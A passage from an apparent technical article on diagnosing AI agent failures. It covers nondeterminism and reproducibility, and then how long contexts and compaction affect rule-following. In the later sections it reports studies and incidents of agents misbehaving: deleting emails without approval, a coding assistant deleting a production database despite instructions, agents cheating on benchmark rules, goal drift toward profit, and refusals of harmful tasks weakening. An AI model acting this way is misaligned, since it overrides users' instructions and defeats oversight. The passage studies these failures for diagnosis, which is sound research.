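Even two sessions on the same version may differ. According to Anthropic's changelog, a release of 4 November removed an earlier fix, so Claude Code can now lose the model's previous reasoning when a user resumes a conversation that began on version 2.1.286 or earlier. Since 30 October, Claude Code in two desktop applications has also summarised conversations of more than 200,000 tokens when the user leaves them idle, and it uses the summary for the next message if the cache has expired. A long break can therefore change what the model reads, and a bug may be impossible to reproduce from a report that doesn't mention the break.

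If a model fails far more often on one platform than on another, given the same context and settings, the model itself is unlikely to be the cause. In August 2025, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on Anthropic's own service, but peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The stray Thai and Chinese characters appeared only on Anthropic's service.

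The most direct test is to send the same context straight to the model, bypassing the harness. If the failure disappears over many attempts, the harness is the likely cause. But if the harness has already deleted a message, copying its request copies the damage, so the developer also has to send the context as it should have been. In the fault of spring 2026, a setting sent with the messages caused old reasoning to be discarded. A developer who sent the full history directly to the model would still have seen the forgetfulness unless they left out that setting.

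Newer tools make lost reasoning easier to detect. Developers can now set Anthropic's API to list, in its response, the reasoning blocks it dropped from a request.

Bypassing the harness does not rule out a fault in the serving system, because the direct request passes through the same servers. A developer has to compare platforms or repeat the request over several days to rule that out. One good answer is weak evidence, because even in the worst hour of August 2025, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests reached the right kind of server.

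## Chance variation and why failures are hard to reproduce

The fifth explanation is chance. An agent can fail a task it usually completes because of an unlucky draw of tokens, even when nothing is wrong with its context, tools or software. In that case there may be nothing to repair, and a developer who reruns the job will probably see it succeed.

Even when a failure happens by chance, the agent's setup can affect how likely it was. Suppose a confusing tool list raises the chance of a wrong call from 0.1% to 1%. Each wrong call still happens by chance, but a clearer list would prevent nine in ten of them on average.

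### Tasks that a model completes only sometimes

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) looked for failures due to chance in the published results of Toolathlon, a benchmark by Li and colleagues. In those results, 22 models from 2025 attempted 108 tasks three times each. The table counts the model-task pairs that had all three attempts.

| Result of three attempts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 286 | 12.5% |
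| Some succeeded and some failed | 515 | 22.5% |
| All failed | 1,485 | 65.0% |

Of the 801 model-task pairs with at least one success, 64% also had at least one failure. By that count, a model that can do a task usually does it unreliably. But these mixed pairs produced only about 15% of all failed runs, and the rest came from pairs with no successes. The true share of failures due to chance is probably higher, because a model with a 20% chance of success would fail three times in a row about half the time.

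Stronger models were more reliable on the tasks they could do. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once on 47% of the tasks it had solved at least once, while Gemini 2.5 Flash failed at least once on every task it had solved.

### Canonical path deviation

Lee attributes the mixed results to unlucky draws that pull an agent away from the tools a task calls for. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs and called this list the canonical path, although it ignores the order of the calls. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number of tools in either. If the list has three tools and a run uses two of them plus one other, its adherence is 2/4, or 0.5. When making the list for each model, Lee left out all runs by that model's own family so that the model wouldn't help set its own standard.

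Lee could make such lists for 488 of the mixed pairs. Adherence averaged about 0.64 in the successful runs and 0.59 in the failed ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077), but it is small. The successful runs adhered more closely in only 60% of the pairs, so adherence is a poor predictor of whether any one run will succeed.

Halfway through the runs, Lee could not yet detect this gap between those that later succeeded and those that later failed. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 23 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually, with each such call making another more likely.

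The paper's subtitle calls this deviation "a Causal Mechanism", but the data don't establish causation. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task rules out differences in model ability and task difficulty, but Lee didn't control which runs followed the path. Lee acknowledges that something else about a run could affect both whether it follows the path and whether it succeeds. For example, a tool timeout might push the agent towards other tools and also make it fail.

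Failure can also cause low adherence. In Lee's example, GLM-4.6 made the same first five tool choices in a failed run as in a successful one, then tried another way of fetching a page, made 32 more calls to tools outside the list and never wrote the file. The missing call to the file-writing tool lowered the run's adherence, but it was also the reason the run failed. We would expect a gap in adherence to appear only towards the end if agents in trouble try other tools or give up early.

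Lee estimates that if the third of runs with the lowest adherence were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not restart any runs, and the estimate assumes that restarted runs would adhere as closely as successful ones.

### Sampling and rounding

The best-known source of variation is sampling, the random choice of each token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how soon sampling makes two runs diverge. They ran three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of 12 set-ups, for a total of 60,000 runs. With the coding model DeepSWE-preview at a temperature of 1, half of all pairs of runs on the same task had diverged by the fifth token.

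Runs diverged even at a temperature of 0, though typically at token 56 instead of token 5. At that temperature, the software should always pick the most likely token, so something other than sampling must have changed which token was most likely.

Failures are hard to reproduce partly because of rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which its parts are added. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model performs huge numbers of additions for every token, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

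### Requests that share a batch

Rounding can make results differ between runs only if the order of the additions changes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that producing a token normally involves no step that depends on which part of the graphics chip (GPU) finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. The post therefore rejects the common explanation that the order changes because a GPU does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

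The order of the additions depends on other people's requests, because a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can compute a whole sum. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and combines the results. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions. The same request can therefore get a different answer at a busy hour than at a quiet one. This is normal behavior, unlike the compiler fault that Anthropic found in 2025, which also came and went with batch size.

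To measure the effect, the company asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. To add up 1,000 numbers, for example, the new software always splits them into groups of 256, 256, 256 and 232, whereas the usual method splits them evenly into as many groups as it takes to keep the chip busy. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new method. The guarantee of identical answers covers only one combination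 of chip and software version, and developers who reach a model through an API depend on the provider to offer it.

Without that fix, a temperature of 0 does little for reproducibility. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it never made the agents' benchmark scores less variable and sometimes made them more variable. With one harness, it also cut DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. A developer who lowers the temperature to make a failure repeatable may therefore study a noticeably worse agent than the one that failed.

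### Tools and websites that change between runs

Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same context would behave differently if its tools returned different results. By the time a developer investigates a failure, a service that timed out may be working again, and a web page the agent read may have changed.

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents cope with unreliable tools. They altered the tools for 1,106 tasks in five ways: outdated documentation, arguments lost on the way to the tool, timeouts and crashes, results in a changed format, and sources that disagreed. Agents could still reach the right answer in every task, for example by trying again. The best of 12 models solved 51% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 73% of those with a changed format but only 36% of those with timeouts and crashes. The researchers built a fault into every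 task, so these results don't show how often such faults occur in ordinary use.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found far less harm when they inserted faults into 20% of tool calls. Most of their 15 models did nearly as well as they did without faults. But according to the outline of their code, the software retried a failed call up to three times before reporting an error. Those retries would have hidden about 90% of the faults, so the agents would have seen an error on only about 2% of calls. A harness that retries failed calls removes much of the variation before it reaches the model.

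### One different word in a Django task

An agent's output becomes part of its next context, so a tiny difference can affect the rest of a run. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task to change how Django, a web framework, loops over pages of results. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

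Both agents then called the same search tool. The first searched a single file and the second searched a whole directory, so the tool returned different text. The harness added that text to each agent's context, so their contexts differed from then on. The first agent put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. The second looked at more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

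Most early differences between runs don't change the outcome. Nearly every pair of runs in the study diverged within the first 1% of its length. Yet when Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, attempted each task five times with one of the harnesses, all five attempts had the same result on about 73% of the tasks.

The Django runs also expose a weakness in Lee's case for gradual drift. Lee compared only the names of the tools, so two runs that called the same tool with different arguments would have looked identical. An early mistake in an argument could determine the outcome without showing up in Lee's measure until much later.

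### How many runs a rare failure needs

If a failure has probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a developer needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A few successful reruns are weak evidence that a problem has gone away. If an agent completes a job 20 times without the reported failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

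Finding out whether a change has helped takes many more runs. The usual approximation for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs under each condition. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To tell a rate of 1% from one of 2%, a developer needs about 2,300 runs per condition, in which they would expect about 23 failures in one group and 46 in the other. To tell 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. Large effects are much cheaper to find, and about 100 runs per condition are enough to tell 1% from 10%.

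Benchmark scores also vary between repeats of the same set-up. Across ten repeats, Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst scores. GitHub's reported gains from a shorter tool list were about the same size. The researchers calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine full benchmark runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs means 18,000 attempts per agent.

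All these figures assume independent runs. A hundred reruns sent to the same faulty server in one afternoon could all fail for the same reason, and would then provide little more evidence than a single run.

### Obstacles to recreating a real session

More runs help only if they recreate the conditions of the original failure. A saved conversation may leave out the system prompt, the tool definitions, the sampling settings or the version of the harness. Even a complete log of requests would not include the batch size, which customers cannot see.

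The context may also contain customer records or private code that the user can't share. Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025 for this reason. A developer can replace the private material with invented text, but this changes the content and length of the context, which may be the suspected causes of the failure.

The developer's copy of the software may also differ from the user's. For example, internal experiments at Anthropic obscured the Claude Code fault of spring 2026. A developer could run the same prompt thousands of times on a test build without triggering the bug.

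Standard tests are also shorter and simpler than much real work. Most of Tian and colleagues' tasks involve about four tools. Rabanser and colleagues stopped each task after five or ten minutes, and Bjarnason and colleagues chose harnesses that never compact the context. None of these tests would reveal a failure that appears on the second day of a session with 90 tools connected.

Short tests miss rare failures even when the failure rate per step doesn't rise with length. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of an anomaly at every step. A developer would need 15 sessions of 200 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing one, but about 600 tests of five steps.

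### Measurements of consistency

Several studies in 2026 measured how much agents vary when the task stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark was GAIA and the other simulated customer service. Their outcome consistency score for a task is

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. With five attempts, a single odd result lowers the score to 0.36, and a split of three to two lowers it to 0.04.

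Scores were low even for the newest models, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest this is because large models can solve a task in more ways.

Another possible explanation is the formula for outcome consistency. When a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score for that task falls from 1 to about 0. Weak models score 1 on every task they always fail, so outcome consistency should always appear next to the success rate. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

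Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared the steps agents took across repeated runs, as well as the outcomes. Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, did 19 office tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1. The tools were simulated and always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. Part of that gap arises because the arguments count as a complete mismatch wherever two runs used different tools at the same step. Fewer than 5% of final messages matched word for word.

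Agents failed more often when their choice of tools varied between runs. They were right 90% of the time where the sequences of tools were most alike, compared with 61% where the sequences differed more. Variation in the arguments showed no clear link with success, probably because much of it was trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between runs arose in the first two steps and recommends that developers monitor those steps. But even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps at which runs could diverge.

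An agent's average score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary widely. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, GPT-5.4's success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across three full runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. These results are compatible because random variation on individual tasks can largely cancel out in the average. If every task in a set of 500 were a coin flip, the overall score would still fall within about 4 points of 50% in 95% of runs.

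Some of the variation comes from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* also had a language model grade the same recorded runs three times. The standard deviation was 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6, compared with 1.21 and 0.70 when the agents reran the tasks. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, but a failure that disappears when checked again may have disappeared because the grading changed.

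Runs can also vary in whether they finish. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that tests car infotainment systems. The agent repeated six tests five times each, and 25 of the 30 results matched the most common result for their test. Whenever it reached a verdict on a given test, the verdict was the same. The runs without a verdict hit a step limit or ran out of retries. A developer who counted them as wrong verdicts would look for the wrong fault.

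### What it means to reproduce a failure

A developer who sets out to reproduce a failure may be trying to get any of these:

- Identical output: the rerun matches the original token for token.
- The same failure: the agent makes the same kind of error again, perhaps in different words or at another step.
- The same failure rate: the error occurs about as often as it did before, under the same stated conditions.

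To find out whether a longer context or more tools caused an error, investigators need to know how often it occurs, because both explanations are claims about how likely the error is. Suppose an agent posts to the wrong channel in 3% of runs with 60 tools connected and in 3% of runs with six. Comparing the two rates shows that the extra tools did not cause the errors, which the individual failures could not show.

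Getting identical output on every run cannot replace measuring how often an agent fails. An exact replay repeats a single sample, however often the developer runs it. Removing a tool or shortening a message changes the model's context, so the replay is no longer exact. Identical output is also a poor test of whether behaviour has changed, because answers can differ in wording and still agree. Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers came in 80 versions, but they agreed on where Feynman was born, since some said Queens and others said New York City, which includes Queens.

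Exact replay is useful for finding faults in the serving system. If the calculations no longer depend on the batch, the same request should give the same text at a temperature of 0 on identical servers, so any difference points to a fault in one of them. With ordinary serving software, differences are expected even when there is no fault.

Reproducing a failure even once is still a useful first step. It confirms that the report was accurate and lets the developer save everything the original log left out. It also helps them define the error precisely enough to count, which they need to do before they can measure how often it occurs.

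Some failures are serious enough to act on without an estimate of how often they happen. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Taking away the assistant's permission to delete databases would be sensible after one such failure, even if it happened in only one run in 100,000.

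## Whether long contexts weaken instructions and safety behaviour

Most of the failures described so far are errors of competence, such as miscopying a number, overlooking a page of results, or calling the wrong tool. A long run might also lead an agent to break a rule it had been following, take up a different goal, or carry out a harmful request that it would have refused at the start.

There are two possible explanations for an agent breaking a rule during a long task, and they call for different remedies. The agent may forget the rule, either because it drops out of the context or because it stays there but stops affecting what the model does. Better memory would fix this. Alternatively, the agent may be disposed to break the rule when doing so helps it finish the task. A long task then gives it more opportunities to break the rule, and an agent with perfect memory would do so just as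 often.

### Risk per step and risk per run

A higher rate of misconduct in longer runs fits both readings, since longer runs contain more violations even at a constant risk per step. If that risk is h, the chance of at least one violation in n independent steps is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

With h at 0.1%, that chance is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. To see whether the risk has risen, a developer has to convert the rate per run, R, back into a rate per step:

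h = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n).

If 80% of the 1,000-step runs contained a violation, for example, the average rate per step would be 0.16%. The larger number of steps alone could not explain the increase from 0.1%.

The conversion can still mislead when tasks differ. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a risk of 1% per step and the other half carry none. Among runs with no violation so far, the average risk is 0.5% at step 1 but only 0.27% at step 100, because most of the risky runs have already gone wrong. A real increase in risk could be hidden behind that fall. Steps differ too, since a rule against deleting emails only matters when the agent has some reason to delete one. It is better to measure violations per opportunity, by making the same request at different points in the same task. The two readings then predict different results:

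| Measurement | Forgetting | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per opportunity as the run gets longer | Rise | Stay about level |
| Violations after someone restates the rule | Fall back to the early rate | Change little |
| The agent's answer when asked what the rule is | Often wrong or missing | Correct |

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a fund's shares with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. In the hardest tests, the agent first had to pursue profit for a set number of steps as a means to its original goal, then return to that goal by itself. Meanwhile, it received emails and news articles containing arguments for profit, but no instruction to change its goal. The main drift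 score was the drop in the share of the budget invested in suitable companies, compared with an undisturbed run. A drop from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

The team tested four models from 2024 with 20 random seeds. When the agents faced only the emails and articles, a prompt telling them to ignore every other objective nearly eliminated drift. The same kind of prompt was not enough to prevent drift once the agents had spent time pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, and drift grew with more steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares in all 240 runs, including those after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes left a few of the old shares unsold.

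Length does not seem to have been the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier trades, which would resemble the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with sums. They also replaced the agents' earlier turns with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these turns. But an agent that copies random strings makes no trades, which counts as maximum drift even though the agent has not adopted another goal. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

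Newer models drifted much less in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure in models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had each model continue from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

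With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal after the takeover but struggled to pursue it. In tests where the goal changed partway through, several models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the old ones. These agents had not forgotten their goal, so better memory would not have helped. But leaving old shares unsold is also weak evidence that a model is disposed to pursue the wrong goal. Some of the drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares it already held. The results also changed in a simulated emergency room, so the trading figures may not apply to other work.

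### Refusals that move in both directions

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse fewer harmful requests as the context grows, as they should if long contexts simply wore down safety training. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require several tool calls, along with harmless tasks for comparison. They chose the easiest tasks so that the models' ability would not limit the results, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding.

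Padding affected the four models' refusal rates differently. With random tokens after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often near the limit of its context window.

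A change in a model's refusal rate is hard to interpret when the model also becomes less able to complete tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that refuses less often but can no longer complete a task has not become more dangerous in practice. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals.

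Ordinary sessions don't have random tokens after a request. Padding before the request is closer to a long history, and it lowered performance on harmful tasks less than padding after it. The study is good evidence that refusal rates measured in short contexts may not hold in long ones, but it does not show that safety behaviour generally weakens.

### Rules lost in compaction

Forgetting is easiest to show when the rule is no longer in the context. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then routine work, then a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule while the full history was visible, but after one compaction they did so in 30% of runs.

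The summaries explain the difference. In 81 sampled runs, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary included it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary omitted it. Restoring the rule to a summary that had omitted it reduced GLM-5.1's violations from 60% to zero. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's.

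These results strongly support the forgetting explanation, but the test could reveal little about the models' dispositions. Most of the rules were company policies that a model could not infer. An agent that emails a lawyer as asked isn't meaningfully misbehaving if it has no sign that the company forbids it. For rules that models tend to follow without instruction, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, violations rose by only 6 percentage points, compared with 50 for company policies. The contexts were also short, at 5,900 tokens in Chen's check that length alone did no harm.

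Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a longer context and a more serious action in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". At 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the history, and the agent then received a scripted request to continue. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. These results are not fully comparable, because the agent received the request to continue only after compaction.

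The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and 28 of those (37%) ended in deletions, compared with two of the 25 (8%) in which the instruction survived. When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. Losing the instruction therefore accounts for more than half of the violations, but not necessarily all of them. The other 13 may not reflect a disposition to break the rule either. In one session the paper describes, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so a restated rule would conflict with a false description of the task.

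The researchers also inserted instructions into long histories and had several programs and models compact the histories. On average, only 17% of the instructions remained. In another approach, a small model read only the user's messages and kept a separate list of standing instructions. Adding this list to the summary preserved more than 90% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, the share that followed the instruction rose from about 54% to at least 93%.

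Commercial coding agents seem to keep more of users' instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary preserved 81% of the constraints users had given. The summaries omitted product requirements 6% of the time, instructions about how to work 36% of the time, and instructions about what to leave alone 37% of the time. An agent can often recover a product requirement from the files it has written, but those files rarely record what the user told it not to touch.

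Long autonomous runs go through many compactions, and the summaries tend to lose more instructions as the run continues. Salle and colleagues ran agents on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program without copying the original, wrapping it or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the harness instructed them to keep constraints. Some of that increase may reflect which models reached a tenth compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

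Some agents on this benchmark cheated, but in those runs the cheating began before the first compaction, so a rule lost in a summary cannot explain why they started. The researchers suggest that cheating may instead cause the omission, because an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it. This timing is the best evidence here that the agents were disposed to cheat, though it does not rule out another kind of forgetting. The harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or more, so a model might have stopped applying a rule that was still present near the start of a long context.

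### Rules that the model can still state

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether a rule loses its effect while it remains in the context, by measuring compliance at fixed points in a conversation about a server fault. The agent read eight formatting rules at turn 2. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for an incident report that tested all eight. Because the request was the same each time, this gives a rate per opportunity, which longer conversations cannot inflate by giving the agent more chances to break a rule.

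Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Of the four models with separate results for each rule, three broke prohibitions more often than requirements, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.

Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution. The conversation history may also contribute, because each reply with an incident number gives the model another example of compliance to copy, while a single reply with bullet points gives it an example of a violation. Restating the rules early enough restored compliance, as would be expected if the model had been forgetting them. But a ban on bullet points is a poor proxy for a ban on deleting data, because a model gains little by breaking the formatting rule and safety training doesn't reinforce it.

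*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in ordinary conversations, also found that accuracy per turn declined as conversations went on and dropped noticeably whenever the user added another constraint. Part of the decline in a long session may therefore come from having more rules to satisfy at once, and restating the rules would not fix that part.

Other evidence suggests that models can recall a rule and still fail to follow it. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a rule and tested them between turns 3 and 12. Whenever a model failed, they asked it to state the rule in a copy of the conversation, and it did so correctly in 70 of 79 cases. The success rate was 91% on turn 3 and 90% on turn 12. The exact figures should be treated with caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures and two of the paper's tables disagree about GPT-5.4-mini's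 scores.

When models broke rules they could still state, many of the failures were mistakes in carrying out the rule rather than evidence of a disposition to break it. In an extension to 50 turns, models recalled every numerical rule at the greatest depth but followed only 79% of them. All five failures involved counting something within the reply, which a model can get wrong without forgetting the rule or choosing to ignore it.

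The recall question, like the recitation test that Du and colleagues used, prompts the model to look for the rule, which an ordinary request does not. Reminding the models of the rule fully corrected about 49 of the 79 failures, although they could already state it in most cases. Correct recall is therefore weak evidence against the kind of forgetting that affects an agent's next action.

### What happened when OpenAI trained for memory

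OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts (a rollout is one complete run). When OpenAI trained a model to remember them better, it remained aligned through longer rollouts. This suggests that the misconduct came at least partly from forgetting instructions, not only from a disposition unrelated to memory.

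OpenAI gives no figures for this result, so it is unclear how much misconduct remained or whether the rate per step fell. The training may also have changed more than memory. Developers usually test whether an agent remembers a rule by checking whether it follows the rule, so training on such a test would reward obedience as well as recall, and could make the agent less inclined to break rules.

None of these studies measured enough to distinguish the two interpretations for serious misconduct. Gamage repeated one request at different depths, but tested only formatting rules, over at most 25 turns. Wang and colleagues restated an important rule, but only at one point, just after compaction. Salle and colleagues observed cheating on long tasks but did not test whether a reminder would have stopped it.

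A fuller test would give an agent the same opportunity to break a serious rule at steps 10, 100 and 1,000 of one task, with and without a reminder of the rule, and repeat each condition many times. If violations were more frequent at later steps, and a reminder at step 1,000 brought them back to the rate at step 10, forgetting would explain the increase. Any violations that remained would need another explanation, possibly a disposition to break the rule.

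## Controlled tests that vary context and tools separately

Users may report that an agent "gets confused" after a couple of hours or after they connect a new server. These reports don't show how often the problem occurs, and several things have usually changed by the time someone complains. To look for the cause, a developer can define one anomaly and count how often it occurs while varying context length and tool count separately.

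### From a complaint to a count

Confusion has to be measured through errors that a program can count, such as runs in which an agent posts to a channel other than the one the user named. The counting rule needs care because it can determine the result in advance. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave small open models chains of up to eight tool calls, each of which depended on the one before. They first compared every call with a fixed correct sequence. None of the 869 calls that followed an error counted as correct, and almost none could have, because the correct values depended on numbers the model never saw.

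The team then rescored the same outputs, counting a call as correct if it was right for the value the model actually had. Under this rule, an earlier error reduced the chance of a correct call by about 15% in one model and 32% in another, with wide margins of error. A developer using the first rule would have concluded that these agents never recover from a mistake.

Next, the developer freezes everything not under test: the exact model version, the harness version, the prompt and the sampling settings. The developer also replaces live tool responses with recorded ones, so that a search returns the same text each time. If the agent makes a call that the recording doesn't contain, a simulated tool has to answer it. The developer then checks that the anomaly still occurs at about its old rate. If it disappears once the tools are frozen, the live tools were probably part of the cause.

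The developer changes something only after that. Removing one component and measuring the effect is called ablation. Anthropic ablated lines of Claude Code's system prompt in 2026.

### Separating tool count from context length

Tool count and context length are confounded, because every connected tool adds to both. In an extreme case from *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the definitions of 120 tools for managing cloud networks took up more than 166,000 tokens on two Qwen models. As the tool list grew, the share of requests on which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. Either the extra choices or the extra tokens could have caused this increase.

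*InData* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis, has the same problem. Small models did better with only the tools each question needed, while large models did better with all 100 tools.

A developer can separate the two by replacing removed definitions with neutral text of the same length. Suppose an agent has 60 tools with definitions of 200 tokens each, and its tasks need only six. The test then has three versions:

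- all 60 tools
- six tools, plus 10,800 tokens of neutral text
- six tools and nothing else

Adding the neutral text to the six tools shows the effect of length. Replacing that text with the other 54 tools shows the effect of the tools themselves. *Back to the Question* (2026) makes a similar comparison with models that read images, using plain black images of the same size in place of distracting ones. Applied to tools, its formula is

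share of harm due to the tools = (loss with 60 tools − loss with neutral text) / loss with 60 tools,

with both losses measured against the six tools alone. If the 60 tools lower the success rate by 10 points and the neutral text lowers it by four, the tools themselves account for 60% of the harm.

The padding has to match in token count and position as well as word count. The 120 cloud tools took up about 56,000 tokens with a more efficient tokenizer, so developers should measure length with the tokenizer of the model they are testing. In a test of agent memory, *RoutePrism* (2026) added neutral text to match both the total length and the position of the question, and the difference under study remained.

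Good padding also matches the structure and length of the text it replaces. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) replaced data-science instructions with a guide to arranging an office supply station. The guide had similar headings, steps and examples, and was within 1% of the original's length.

Any filler may affect results. Du and colleagues found that essays did more harm than blank space. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tried several kinds of padding to test whether the number of answer options or the length of the prompt made questions harder. Results were mostly stable, which suggests that length was not the main problem, but some models were sensitive to English padding. Using two kinds of filler would reveal such a sensitivity.

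### Similar and dissimilar tools

If the 60 tools do more harm than neutral text, the cause could be their number or their similarity to one another. To find out which, the developer tests two lists of 60 tools. Both include the needed tools, but the other 54 are unrelated tools in one list and near-copies of the needed tools in the other.

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested skills, which are packaged instructions that a model selects much as it selects a tool. The model always chose correctly from 20 skills when none closely resembled another, and about 95% of the time when the 20 skills were of mixed similarity.

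Recording how each wrong tool relates to the right one also helps. The 100-tool test set in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) includes near-duplicates such as "search_emails" and "search_email_ids", tools from unrelated fields, and tools that are useful only later, such as "update_event" before the agent knows which event to update. A developer could rename the near-duplicates, disconnect the unrelated tools, and hide the tools for later steps until the agent needs them.

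### An invented example with two conditions

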